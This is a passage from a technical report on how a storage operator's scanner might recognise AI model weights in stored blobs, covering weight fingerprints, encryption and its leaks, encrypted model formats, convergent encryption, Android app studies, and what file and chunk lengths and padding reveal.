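Zhang, Xu and Zheng report 99.6% accuracy in their largest test, which covered 65 models from seven base models. They chose the threshold of 24 because it gave the best accuracy on those same models, which slightly inflates the result, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%. The main failure was a model merged with a very small proportion of another model's weights.

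The eight-number fingerprint did less well when He and colleagues extended their test from 29 pairs to 120, drawn from 25 models. With a threshold of 0.9, it matched 27 of 30 related pairs but also 4 of 90 unrelated ones. Eight numbers describe little more than how a quantity rises and falls with depth, and that pattern can be similar in unrelated networks. At the same error rate, comparing one blob with all 1,600 base models would give about 70 false matches. He and colleagues also found that changes aimed at the fingerprint could lower the similarity of a related pair to 0.89, just below the threshold, while making the model only about 3% worse at predicting text by the usual measure. For now, the method is better suited to producing a shortlist that the scanner can check with SELF or the bit distance.

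### Extensive fine-tuning

Older fingerprints based on weights hold up less well after extensive fine-tuning. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested two, both from an earlier method called HuRef. PCS treats each model's weights as one long list and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. ICS does the same with combinations of matrices that reordering doesn't affect. Both give 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones, and Tang's team counted 0.5 or more as a match. The next table sets their results beside the SELF distances for the same models, all derived from Llama 2 7B. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

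| Model | Further training (tokens) | PCS | ICS | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.86 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.46 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.463 | 1.21 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.018 | 12.66 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.016 | 12.71 |

After 500 billion tokens, ICS no longer shows a relationship and PCS is barely above the threshold. SELF still matches all five models comfortably, but those figures come from its developers. Tang and colleagues did not test SELF or the gate-matrix method.

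Measurements of the same fingerprint can also differ. Zhang, Xu and Zheng reprint a PCS value of 0.025 for WizardMath, but Tang's team measured 0.9996. Tang's team paired corresponding weights before comparing them, and the lower figure may come from a comparison made without that step.

In a broader test, PCS missed about 8% of related pairs and ICS about 6%, but neither matched any of the hundreds of unrelated pairs. A match from either is therefore good evidence that two models are related, but a failure to match is only weak evidence that they are unrelated if one of them may have had a lot of further training.

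Tang's team proposes running both models on the same 200 texts and comparing how much each layer changes the numbers passing through it, instead of comparing weights. In the team's own test, this method correctly classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs. However, it needs a complete working model, which a scanner with scattered chunks doesn't have.

The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists distillation and merging among the changes that weight fingerprints typically handle badly. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, without copying its weights. Zhang, Xu and Zheng tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found each within 5 of the Qwen or Llama model whose weights it started from. A scanner would trace those weights to Qwen or Llama but find no sign of DeepSeek-R1.

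### What each method needs

| Method | What the scanner needs from the blob | Modified copies it can match |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | One intact tensor or chunk | None, apart from the parts that are still identical |
| Bit distance | Weights in the same format, aligned with the reference | Fine-tuned versions, unless the changes are large |
| Singular values | Whole matrices of known shape | Reordered, fine-tuned, and many pruned or quantized versions |

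The last requirement is hard to meet on a network that stores chunks. SELF needs sixteen attention matrices, which for Llama 2 7B in BF16 fill 2,048 chunks of 256 kB. The gate matrices of Llama 3.1 8B fill 14,336 chunks. The scanner also needs the row length, because splitting the same numbers into rows of a different length changes the singular values. A format can swap rows and columns without affecting the singular values.

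No method can identify a model that is missing from the reference collection. If a company trained a model from scratch and never published it, its hashes match nothing, and its distances to the reference models look like those between any two unrelated models. The comparison may still hint at the model's origin if the collection includes another model by the same developer. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) treats belonging to the same series as a separate level of relationship, closer than independent origins but more distant than a shared base model.

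The collection also needs regular updating. In slides on their storage system, Wang and colleagues say that model hubs grew from 0.28 to more than 77 petabytes. If most new files are fine-tuned versions, as they were in 2025, a collection of base models will go out of date much more slowly than a list of file hashes.

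## What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Encryption defeats every test described so far if the user encrypts properly and keeps the key secret. Cryptographers define exactly what it means for ciphertext to look random, and no practical test can pick out encrypted weights by their bytes if the encryption meets that definition. The definition doesn't cover file names, unencrypted headers or the software stored next to a file. Someone who identifies encrypted weights has usually relied on one of these or on a mistake in the encryption.

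### A game between a tester and an encryptor

The definition takes the form of a game. *New Blockcipher Modes of Operation* (2006) uses a strong version, in which a tester tries to tell ciphertext from a random string of the same length:

1. The encryptor picks a secret key at random and tosses a coin.
2. The tester sends any file it likes. If the coin landed heads, the encryptor returns the encrypted file. If it landed tails, the encryptor returns random bits of the same length.
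3. The tester can repeat step 2 many times, choosing each file after seeing the earlier answers.
4. The tester guesses "encrypted" or "random".

The tester's score is its advantage:

advantage = |P("encrypted" after heads) − P("encrypted" after tails)|

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect tester has an advantage of 1. Encryption is sound in this sense if every efficient tester, meaning one that finishes in a feasible time, has a negligible advantage. The definition is limited to efficient testers because one with unlimited time could try every key.

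Now suppose a scanner had a test that flagged encrypted weights more often than encrypted backups of equal length. Let *p_w* be the share of encrypted weights it flags, *p_b* the share of encrypted backups, and *r* the share of random strings of that length. Then

p_w − p_b = (p_w − r) + (r − p_b)

At least one of the two terms on the right must be at least half the total. If it is the first, a tester can play the game by sending in a model and running the scanner's test on the answer; if it is the second, the tester can send in a backup instead. For example, a test that flagged 60% of encrypted models and 40% of encrypted backups would give one of these testers an advantage of at least 0.1. An advantage that large would break the cipher, so no such test exists if the cipher is sound.

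The argument doesn't depend on how the test works. It covers entropy, byte histograms and neural networks alike. Training a classifier on huge numbers of encrypted files wouldn't help either, because the tester in the game can already collect labelled examples encrypted under the very key it is trying to beat. If a classifier did separate encrypted models from encrypted backups in an experiment, the likely explanation would be a leftover header, a difference in length or a fault in the encryption. (EnCoD's success at telling compressed files from encrypted ones is no exception, since only one of those two groups is encrypted.)

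### How far to trust the cipher

Most storage software uses AES, which encrypts 16 bytes at a time, with a mode of operation, which is a method for applying AES to longer files. In counter mode, the software encrypts successive counter values with AES and combines the results with the file by XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The starting value, or nonce, is stored unencrypted and doesn't count as part of the ciphertext in the game.

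Grenet's *IND-CPA security of CTR mode from a PRF (sketch of the proof)* compares AES in CTR mode with an imaginary scheme in which a truly random function replaces AES. That function gives a fresh random block for each counter value. XORing a file with these blocks produces random bits whatever the file contains, so nobody could tell encrypted weights from other encrypted data. Any test that could do so under the real scheme could therefore be used to tell AES from a random function.

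AES is known to differ from a random function in one way, but the difference is useless to a scanner. AES never gives the same output for two different counter values, whereas a random function occasionally would. A 16 GB model has a billion 16-byte blocks, and the chance that a random function would repeat any output across them is about 1 in 7 × 10^20. Nobody has proved that AES has no larger flaw. Confidence in it comes from more than two decades of public attempts to break it.

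### When the premises fail

The result needs a sound cipher, a secret key, fresh randomness for each file and files of equal length.

A good cipher can be insecure if it is used in an unsuitable mode. The basic US standard defines five modes, and according to *Status Update on the Review of the NIST Block Cipher Modes* (Mouha, 2022), all except ECB are secure when an attacker can choose the files to be encrypted. ECB encrypts each 16-byte block on its own, so identical blocks produce identical ciphertext. This reveals more about a typical backup, which often contains long runs of zeros and repeated pages, than about weights. A 16-byte block holds eight BF16 weights, and for idealized weights the chance that any two blocks in a 16 GB model match is about one in several million. Many repeated blocks would therefore be evidence that the data is not ordinary weights.

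Homemade ciphers can be much weaker. Some programs only XOR the file with a short repeating key. If the key is 16 bytes long, every sixteenth byte of the file is XORed with the same key byte. This may change the byte values at those positions, but it preserves how unevenly they are distributed. The high bytes of BF16 weights therefore keep their low entropy, and a search for a repeating stride will find them.

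If the key leaks, the scanner can decrypt the file and run all the earlier tests. The same is true if the password is guessable, and a correct guess is easy to recognize because the decrypted file has a valid safetensors or GGUF header.

Reusing a nonce is a subtler mistake. Suppose a program encrypts files *A* and *B* in counter mode with the same key and the same nonce. Both files are then combined with the same stream *S*, which cancels out when the scanner compares the ciphertexts:

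(A ⊕ S) ⊕ (B ⊕ S) = A ⊕ B

If both files are BF16 models with their tensors in the same positions, the average number of 1 bits per weight in this result equals the bit distance that Wang and colleagues use to compare models. The scanner could therefore recognize that the models belong to the same family without decrypting either file.

Disk encryption commonly uses XTS, a mode that adds no fresh randomness when a sector is rewritten, because storing it would take extra space. The encrypted result depends only on the key, the data and the position on the disk. A single copy of the disk still looks random, but a scanner can compare copies from two different days to find which 16-byte blocks changed. It can't recover what they contain.

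Equal length is probably the premise that fails most often, since encryption hardly changes a file's length unless the software adds padding.

### Markers on encrypted containers

Many encryption programs put an unencrypted header in front of the ciphertext so that they can recognize their own files and find the right key.

| Container | How it opens | What else anyone can read |
|---|---|---|
| LUKS (Linux disk encryption) | 4C 55 4B 53 BA BE in hexadecimal, or "LUKS" and two more bytes | The cipher and mode |
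| age (file encryption) | The text "age-encryption.org/v1" | The type of each key that can open the file |
| OpenPGP (messages and files) | One byte, often 84, 85 or 8C. The text version opens with a "BEGIN PGP MESSAGE" line. | Usually the ID of the recipient's key |

A scanner can use these markers to distinguish encrypted files from data that merely looks random, such as the output of a good compressor. The OpenPGP byte is too short to be reliable alone, so the scanner also has to parse the fields after it. None of the markers depends on what the user encrypted. A key ID may lead an investigator to a person, but that person could have used the key to encrypt any kind of file.

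A LUKS container also hides the sizes of individual files, since the whole file system is inside it. Some programs, such as VeraCrypt, write no marker. A chunk from the middle of the ciphertext has no marker in any of these formats, so the scanner can establish only that it looks random.

### Model files with readable headers

Software that runs models often needs the names and shapes of the tensors before it loads them. Encrypting a whole safetensors file hides this information and prevents programs from loading one tensor at a time. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends safetensors to encrypt the tensors but leave the header readable. The format is intended for companies that want to distribute a model without revealing its weights, and is so far a proof of concept.

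Each encrypted tensor has its own random key, which the software encrypts with a master key. The file contains the encrypted tensor keys but not the master key. The extra values needed for decryption go into the header, so an encrypted tensor takes up the same number of bytes as before. A BF16 matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers still fills 117,440,512 bytes, and the consistency checks for an ordinary safetensors header still pass. An existing safetensors program can load the file, but the numbers it gets will be meaningless.

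The scanner can read all of the following without a key:

- the name, shape, number format and position of every tensor, which normally reveal the design of the network;
- `__crypto_keys__`, which describes the keys and can include an address for obtaining them or certificates;
- `__encryption__`, which lists the encrypted tensors and the values needed to decrypt them with the master key;
- `__policy__`, which sets out the conditions for loading the model or releasing the key;
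- `__signature__`, a digital signature that covers the header.

The presence of `__crypto_keys__` distinguishes an encrypted file from an ordinary one. A certificate or a key server's address might also identify the publisher, which an unencrypted safetensors file often doesn't do. Encryption adds about 0.25 KB per tensor. For Qwen3-8B, which has 399 tensors, that comes to 99 KB in a file of about 16 GB.

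The format also allows partial encryption. Zhu and colleagues suggest that users encrypt only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts of a model to save time. In their test on Qwen3-8B, encrypting a random 10% of the tensors made saving the file only about 5% slower. That would leave about 359 tensors readable, and the scanner could match them to a public base model by hash or bit distance. The encrypted tensors would remain hidden, but there would be little doubt that the file contained model weights.

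If every tensor is encrypted, the header is still strong evidence that the file contains a model, but it isn't proof, just as it isn't in an ordinary safetensors file. The signature doesn't make it proof, because anyone can sign a false header with their own key. Only someone with the master key can check whether the bytes decrypt to anything.

### Keys derived from the content

Sound encryption raises storage companies' costs because it prevents them from detecting duplicate files. If a thousand customers upload the same model unencrypted, the company can store it once, but if each customer encrypts it under a different key, the company has to store all thousand copies.

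Convergent encryption solves this by deriving the key from the file. Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart, in *Message-Locked Encryption and Secure Deduplication*, analyse it as one of a family of such methods. For a file *M*, a hash function *H* and a cipher *E*, the key *K*, the ciphertext *C* and the tag *T* that the server uses to find duplicates are

K = H(M), C = E(K, M), T = H(C)

Two users with the same file get the same key, ciphertext and tag without communicating. Anyone with a copy of a public model can therefore encrypt it the same way and look for the result on the server. With a list of *s* candidate files, this takes at most *s* trials. Encrypting the 26 TB of base models on Hugging Face would take around seven hours at one gigabyte per second. After that, checking each blob takes only a hash lookup.

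No method of this kind can avoid the problem entirely, because anyone who has the file can compute a key that depends only on the file. Bellare and colleagues therefore require privacy only for unpredictable files. They prove that convergent encryption and three variants produce random-looking ciphertext for such files, assuming the hash behaves as an ideal random function. A company's unpublished model could meet this condition, unlike a model on a public hub. Like any comparison of file hashes, the lookup also fails for fine-tuned versions that are missing from the reference list.

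How much a matching tag proves depends on the variant. In one that the Tahoe file system uses, the tag is a hash of the key, *T* = *H*(*K*), and the server reads it from the end of the uploaded file instead of calculating it. A scanner can then compute a reference model's tag by hashing the model and hashing the result, without encrypting anything. But an uploader can attach one file's tag to another file's ciphertext, so a scanner who relied on these tags could report a well-known model where the server holds something else. Plain convergent encryption doesn't have this weakness because its tag is computed from the ciphertext.

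Some services also tell a customer during upload that the file is already on the server. Any customer with a copy of a model can then upload it to find out whether someone else has stored it, without access to any stored data.

Designers can block these tests, but deduplication usually suffers. In *Thoughts about filerock and dedup* (2013), a discussion on Tahoe's mailing list, a participant weighs a design that allows deduplication against one that prevents such tests, which developers call "confirmation of file" attacks. In *DupLESS*, Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart (2013) propose a compromise in which users obtain their content-derived keys with the help of a key server, so an outsider can no longer work through a list of candidates alone. A scanner with access to the key server could presumably still test candidates by requesting their keys.

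### Encrypted models in Android apps

The main field study of encrypted model files comes from mobile phones. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores to find out how well developers protect the models inside. Their program, ModelXRay, works roughly like this:

1. Search the app's software libraries for words such as "tensorflow", "caffe" or "lstm".
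2. Collect files that have a typical model suffix or are in a folder with a name such as "models".
3. Discard files of 8 KB or less, files with an unlikely suffix such as .jpg, and all files from apps without a machine-learning library.
4. Rule out compressed files by their type and magic number, and classify the remaining files as encrypted if their entropy is above 7.99 bits per byte.

Only the last step looks at the statistics of the bytes, and it can't distinguish an encrypted model from other encrypted data. An encrypted photograph called `face.model` in the same folder would pass all four steps. The evidence that a file was a model came from its name, its folder, its size and the software around it. Some names made the contents fairly obvious. The most widely shared encrypted file was called `SenseID_Motion_Liveness.model`, and another app kept its files in a folder called `encrypted_models`.

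ModelXRay found 1,468 apps with models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. The share of apps with encrypted models was 26% on Google Play, 59% on Tencent My App and 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. Of the 6,522 model files, 4,254 were unencrypted. That is 65%, although the study gives 77%.

Manual checks showed that context was a fairly good guide. Of the 100 files sampled from each source that ModelXRay had identified as models, 97 from Google Play and 91 from the Chinese stores were models. The tool wrongly flagged none of 219 apps without machine learning and missed 30 of 219 apps with it, a miss rate of 13.7%. The study gives 6.8% because it divides by all 438 apps. The missed apps used frameworks whose names were not on the keyword list. File names were less dependable, as 24 of 100 apps that the researchers inspected followed no clear naming convention and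 some used generic endings such as .bin or .dat.

The entropy threshold has a weaker basis. Sun and colleagues set it at the average for ten encrypted files, after comparing them with 30 files in three unencrypted formats. It is too high for small files. Perfectly random bytes have a measured entropy of only about 7.98 in an 8 KB file, and the file must be about 18 KB to reach 7.99. ModelXRay would therefore class many encrypted files between 8 and 18 KB as unencrypted. The entropy of losslessly compressed weights is also close to the threshold. By a rough calculation, a DFloat11 file has an entropy of about 7.98, and better compression of the exponents would not lower it.

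The researchers also ran 82 of the apps whose models appeared to be encrypted. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so the phone's memory holds a readable copy for a time. The machine-learning function started in 29 apps, and the researchers recovered models from 18 of them (62%, though the study gives 66%), confirming that the encrypted files were models. But of 23 Google Play apps tested, two turned out not to use encryption and one didn't use machine learning.

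The scanner could also recognize encrypted models because many apps shipped identical files. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app, and the same liveness-detection file appeared in 81 apps. Developers had bought a model from a supplier and shipped the supplier's encrypted file unchanged, so a hash of the ciphertext was enough to find every copy without breaking the cipher. Once somebody has decrypted one copy, the hash also shows which other files contain the same model. The 18 recovered models accounted for files in 347 apps.

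*An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2022) later applied the same threshold to a larger collection of 23,466 models and classed 520 as encrypted. The paper gives this share as 0.25%, but 520 of 23,466 is 2.2%. The two studies drew on different collections of apps and selected model files differently, so the low figure doesn't show that developers had stopped encrypting. Li and colleagues tried to validate the threshold by opening 50 of the flagged files with a model viewer and with the official loading software, and none opened. Encrypted models would fail to open, but so would damaged files or encrypted files of any other kind.

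Both studies concern phone apps, where a scanner has the whole package. The models Sun's team recovered were between 60 KB and 20 MB, far smaller than a modern language model. The operator of a storage network may have only a few encrypted chunks, with no folder, software library or useful name. In that case, the entropy test is the only one of ModelXRay's four steps that can still be used.

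## What sizes reveal, with and without encryption

Anyone who stores a blob knows its length, even if the contents are encrypted. The weights of a known model take up a fixed number of bytes, so a scanner can calculate the length to look for.

A matching length is fairly weak evidence, because many models share the same design and a file that isn't a model can have the same length by chance. Some backup programs reveal much more, because they cut each file at points that depend on its contents and expose the length of every piece to the server.

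### From a model's shape to its size

Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and represents each one with 4,096 numbers. Its embedding table is therefore a 128,256 × 4,096 matrix, and a second matrix of the same shape turns the results back into tokens. Between the two matrices are 32 identically structured layers, then a final norm, which is a small tensor that rescales the results.

Each layer contains four attention matrices (two of 4,096 by 4,096 and two of 1,024 by 4,096), three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, and two norms of 4,096 numbers:

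41,943,040 + 176,160,768 + 8,192 = 218,112,000

The whole model therefore has

2 × 128,256 × 4,096 + 32 × 218,112,000 + 4,096 = 8,030,261,248

parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 16,060,522,496 bytes in BF16. A safetensors header for the model's 291 tensors adds roughly 30 kB, if each entry takes a little over 100 bytes.

Small design changes affect the total size. Each extra vocabulary entry adds a row to both large matrices, which takes 16,384 bytes in total. Wang and colleagues describe Mistral-7B-v0.3 as almost identical in structure to Llama 3.1 8B apart from those two matrices. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,768 entries, which makes its weights about 1.56 GB smaller.

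Quantization changes the total by an amount that depends on which tensors the software leaves alone. Hugging Face lists an 8-bit (FP8) version of Llama 3 8B Instruct as two files of 5 GB and 4.08 GB. One byte per parameter would give only 8.03 GB. The listed total of 9.08 GB is what results if the two vocabulary matrices and the norms stay in BF16:

| Storage | Bytes before headers |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 32,121,044,992 |
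| BF16 | 16,060,522,496 |
| FP8 layers, BF16 vocabulary matrices and norms | 9,081,200,640 |
| Q8_0 throughout | 8,532,152,576 |
| Q4_K throughout | 4,517,021,952 |

Real GGUF files often mix several formats, so a scanner would need a separate reference length for each common recipe.

### Sets of files

Developers usually publish a large model as a numbered set of files. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3-8B Files* lists four, of 4.6, 4.7, 4.6 and 1.1 "GB". These add up to only 15.0 because the listing apparently uses units of 2^30 bytes. Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-3-8B / model-00003-of-00004.safetensors* lists the third file, 4.6 in PaddleNLP's listing, as 4.92 GB in decimal units.

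Software for saving models commonly packs whole tensors into a file in order, and starts a new file when the next tensor would take the current one past a limit, often 5 billion bytes. Applying this rule to Llama 3 8B reproduces the listed sizes:

| File | Contents | Calculated bytes | In units of 2^30 | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedding table, 9 layers | 4,976,689,152 | 4.63 | 4.6 |
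| 2 | 11 layers and part of another | 4,999,790,592 | 4.66 | 4.7 |
| 3 | Rest of that layer, 10 more, most of the last | 4,915,904,512 | 4.58 | 4.6 |
| 4 | Rest of the last layer, final norm, output matrix | 1,168,138,240 | 1.09 | 1.1 |

Larger models produce a longer pattern. The first 14 of the 30 files in PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct Files* have listed sizes of 4.3, 4.3, 4.7, 4.6 and 4.3, then the same five again, then 4.3, 4.3, 4.7 and 4.6. The same packing rule explains the repetition. Each layer takes up about 1.71 GB, so 14 layers fill exactly five files, and then the cycle repeats.

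Several large blobs of slightly different lengths just under 5 billion bytes, plus a smaller one, are therefore a reason to suspect a model. The different lengths help rule out a split archive, because archiving programs normally make every volume except the last exactly the same length, whereas files packed with whole tensors usually differ by many megabytes. But this is inferred from how the software works, and nobody seems to have measured how often video collections or database backups produce similar sets. The scanner also has to know which blobs belong together, for instance because one account uploaded them within an hour.

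Exact lengths contain another small clue. Hugging Face's *Delete folder huggingface with huggingface_hub*, which records the deletion of a 14-file model, lists the last three lengths as 4,844,633,720, 4,760,685,088 and 3,103,989,456 bytes. All three are multiples of eight, as they would be if the software had rounded each header up to a multiple of eight bytes. Three random lengths would have a 1 in 512 chance of all being multiples of eight. But many other programs align their data this way, so a scanner should give this clue little weight.

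### What a matching length is worth

A file's length is often unique within its collection. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) examined four collections and found that the share of objects with a unique length ranged from 45% of the files in ten colleagues' home directories to 87% of 191,250 YouTube videos. None of the collections consisted of models, and a length that is unique in one collection may be common on a whole network.

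Comparing file lengths more precisely produces fewer accidental matches. Suppose a network holds a million unrelated files between 15.5 and 16.5 GB long, with their lengths spread evenly. A search for the exact length of one reference file would produce 0.001 accidental matches on average. If the tensors are known but the header isn't, and the search has to allow for 40 kB of uncertainty, the average rises to 40. If the length is known only to the nearest 0.1 GB, it rises to 100,000. These figures are only illustrations, because real lengths are less evenly spread. Disk images and split archives, for example, tend to have round sizes.

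Even an exact size match identifies only a design and number format, not a particular model. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files* and *Llama-Guard-3-8B Files* show the same four file sizes as Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 is a later model with different weights, and Llama Guard is a version trained to check text for unsafe content. If the same software wrote the headers, the file sizes of all three probably match to the byte. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, an average of about 280 per base model, and noted that most keep the base model's tensor shapes.

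Length can help a scanner check whether a blob could be a model of a common type. One reference length covers a base model and many of its descendants, including ones published after the scanner's list was compiled, whereas a file hash covers a single file. Length alone does not identify which of those models the blob contains.

An unpublished model of a new design has no reference length, but the scanner could look for a design that would produce the observed length. Any BF16 model built like Llama 3 8B, with rows of 4,096 numbers, has tensor data whose length is a multiple of 8,192 bytes, which is true of only one random length in 8,192. However, the scanner can measure only the combined length of the header and the data. If the header could be anywhere from 20 to 60 kB, the possible data lengths for any file include about five multiples of 8,192, so every file passes the test.

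### What encryption does to a length

Encryption normally adds a small, predictable number of bytes. The backup program restic adds 32 bytes to each piece of data it encrypts. The file-encryption program age adds a short header plus 16 bytes for every 64 KiB, or about 3.9 MB (0.02%) for Llama 3 8B. A scanner that recognizes the encryption program can subtract this overhead and compare the result with its reference lengths as before.

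Putting several files into one encrypted archive hides their separate lengths, as whole-disk encryption does. Compressing a file before encrypting it changes its length, but anyone can compress a public model with the same software and settings and add the compressed length to the reference list.

When a user adds a single encrypted file to IPFS, the default settings split it into chunks of equal length, except for the last. A scanner can learn only the total length from the chunk sizes. Many backup programs split files differently.

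### Chunk lengths in encrypted backups

Backup programs often use content-defined chunking, which keeps most chunk boundaries in place after an edit. *Benchmarking Content-Defined Chunking Algorithms for Data Deduplication* (Gregoriadis, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) describes its most common form. The software slides a small window along the file, computes a number from the bytes inside it, and ends a chunk when the number meets a certain condition, so chunks vary widely in length.

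Alexeev, Percival and Zhang (2025), in *Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking*, examined what these lengths reveal in Tarsnap, Borg and restic. Percival is Tarsnap's developer. They assume that the party trying to learn about the files is the storage server, which never receives the encryption key. All three programs prepare a file in the same order:

1. Cut it into chunks.
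2. Compress each chunk, unless the user has turned compression off.
3. Encrypt each chunk and send it to the server.

Compressing before encrypting is hard to avoid, because the software can't usefully compress ciphertext. It also has to compress chunks separately so that users can retrieve them separately. The server therefore receives separate encrypted chunks, and its operator can see the compressed length of each. Someone watching the network traffic can sometimes estimate the same lengths.

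In Borg and restic, about one position in 2^21 (2.1 million) meets the condition for a cut. The minimum chunk length is half a mebibyte (2^19 bytes) and the maximum is eight mebibytes. Alexeev and colleagues estimate that, for random data, each uncompressed chunk length carries about 21 bits of information, as much as a choice among two million equally likely values. Tarsnap's chunks average about 65,000 bytes, and each length carries 16 or 17 bits.

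A single 16 GB model file would produce about 7,700 chunks at an average of 2^21 bytes. Choosing one of the 447,457 fine-tuned models that Wang and colleagues counted takes only 18.8 bits, so two or three chunk lengths would be enough if the models had nothing in common. (The paper also says that Borg and restic leak about one hundred-thousandth of the data, so that 1.6 MB would be enough to leak 128 bits. That calculation divides bits by bytes. In matching units the share is about one part in 800,000, and a file needs to be about 13 MB long. For language models, either threshold is tiny.)

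The researchers tested the idea by downloading 10,000 songs from a public source and chunking them with Tarsnap. The lengths of the first two compressed chunks identified every song's album, and two or three lengths were enough to identify most songs. The exceptions were songs from a few albums whose MP3 files all began with the same data, usually the cover picture.

Different versions of a model can also share many chunk lengths. If fine-tuning leaves the embedding table of Llama 3 8B unchanged, that table alone accounts for about 500 chunks, and their lengths will be nearly the same in both versions. A scanner should therefore compare lengths from the whole file. Where the weights differ, the cuts will too. Borg decides where to cut by hashing a 4,095-byte window, so changing a few weights in the window is enough to move or remove a cut.

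Chunk lengths can thus distinguish fine-tuned models of exactly the same total size, but only if the scanner already has a copy of the file from which to calculate the expected lengths. An unpublished model produces a list of irregular lengths that the scanner can't match to anything. Having the published base model would help little if fine-tuning had changed most of the weights.

### Secret cuts, fixed cuts and compression

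The scanner also has to know where the backup program would cut the reference file. Borg, restic and Tarsnap use secret settings that differ between users or repositories, so the same model can produce different chunk lengths. BorgBackup's *Security* acknowledges that the program doesn't hide stored chunk sizes and that it relies partly on these secrets to prevent a server from recognizing known files. Without the settings, the scanner can still estimate a file's total size by adding up its chunk sizes, if it can tell which chunks belong to the file. Borg makes those chunks somewhat easier to identify because it tends to store chunks from neighbouring files close together.

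Alexeev and colleagues show that a server can recover the secret settings under some conditions. In *Chunking attacks on Tarsnap (and others)*, Percival (2025) announced a new Tarsnap version with countermeasures. He confirmed that someone who knew the settings could check whether a user had stored a particular public file, but judged that users' secrets were "almost certainly" safe. Restic bundles chunks into larger files, and its developers responded by assigning chunks to those files at random (*Randomize blob to pack file assignment*). This makes it harder for a server to recover the order of the chunk lengths. A music test repeated on current versions might therefore give a different result if the tester did not have the settings.

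Borg users can also choose fixed-size chunks. The lengths visible to the server are then equal except for one shorter remainder, as on IPFS, although compression can make them unequal again.

Compression makes an unknown chunk's original length ambiguous, because chunks of different lengths can compress to the same length. This ambiguity may be small for weights under Borg's default method, lz4, which looks for repeated byte sequences. BF16 weights contain few of these, so most chunks should shrink very little. A scanner with the reference file, the secret settings and the same compressor can avoid the ambiguity by calculating the compressed lengths of the reference file's chunks.

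Compressed lengths can reveal differences in the data even when the chunk boundaries stay the same. In an example from genetic data, Alexeev and colleagues found that a chunk compressed to either 7,050 or 7,051 bytes depending on a single letter of the genome.

### Padding

The simplest padding rule rounds every length up to a multiple of a fixed block, but no single block size suits both small and large files. A block of 1 MB would make a short message thousands of times longer and do almost nothing to disguise the size of a 16 GB model. Rounding up to the next power of two hides much more, but can nearly double a file's length.

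Nikitin and colleagues propose a rule called Padmé that rounds large files more coarsely than small ones. It treats the length like a floating-point number and limits the mantissa to as many bits as the exponent needs. For a length *L*, the calculation has three steps (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down):

1. Find the exponent, E = ⌊log₂ L⌋.
2. Find how many bits are needed to write it, S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1.
3. Round *L* up to the next multiple of 2^(E−S), unless it is one already.

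For Llama 3 8B in BF16, *L* is 16,060,522,496 bytes, which is between 2^33 and 2^34. So *E* = 33, *S* = 6, and the padded length must be a multiple of 2^27, or 134,217,728. Rounding *L* up gives 120 × 2^27, or 16,106,127,360 bytes. Adding a 30 kB header doesn't change the result.

| Rule | Resulting length | Added | Lengths that give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 16,060,522,496 | 0 | 1 |
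| Blocks of 512 bytes | 16,060,522,496 | 0 | 512 |
| Padmé | 16,106,127,360 | 0.28% | 134,217,728 |
| Next power of two | 17,179,869,184 | 7.0% | 8,589,934,592 |

Padmé always adds less than 12% to a file's size. The worst case is a 9-byte file, which it pads to 10 bytes. For files between 8.6 and 17.2 GB, it adds at most about 1.6%.

The remaining leak is measured as the number of bits needed to tell the possible padded lengths apart. Padmé has about 810 possible lengths up to 2^34 bytes, so a padded length reveals at most 10 bits. An exact length reveals up to 34 bits, and a length rounded up to the next power of two reveals about 5. Padmé's leak grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the largest file size.

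The effect on their four collections was large:

| Collection | Unique length before padding | After Padmé | Average increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu packages | 83% | 3% | 3.1% |
| YouTube videos | 87% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Files in home directories | 45% | 8% | 3.6% |
| Websites | 68% | 6% | 3.1% |

Padding to 512 bytes left most lengths as distinctive as before. Rounding to the next power of two left no unique lengths among the videos or packages, but it added more than 40% to file sizes on average.

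Large files are the hardest to protect because fewer other files are close to them in size. A scanner can still tell from the padded length of Llama 3 8B that the original was between 15.97 and 16.11 GB. That range includes versions with up to 2,780 extra vocabulary entries, but excludes the BF16 weights of Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the FP8 version of Llama. How well padding hides the model also depends on how many unrelated files of that size are on the network.

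The sizes of several files together reveal more than the size of a single file. If a user pads the four parts of Llama 3 8B separately, their lengths become 5.03, 5.03, 4.97 and 1.17 GB. The first two lengths are now identical, but an observer can still see three files of similar size and a much smaller one. Nikitin and colleagues designed the padding method for single objects and did not study what several padded objects reveal together.

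The same applies to backup chunks. Debian's *borg-compression.1*, the manual page for Borg's compression settings, lists Padmé among several ways to disguise stored lengths. With Padmé, an uncompressed Borg chunk of between 2^19 and 2^23 bytes has one of only 129 possible lengths, which can carry about 7 bits of information instead of 21. But a 16 GB model still has thousands of chunks, and a scanner with the reference file and the secret settings would normally need only a few dozen padded lengths to recognize it.

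## The limits of hiding weights inside other files

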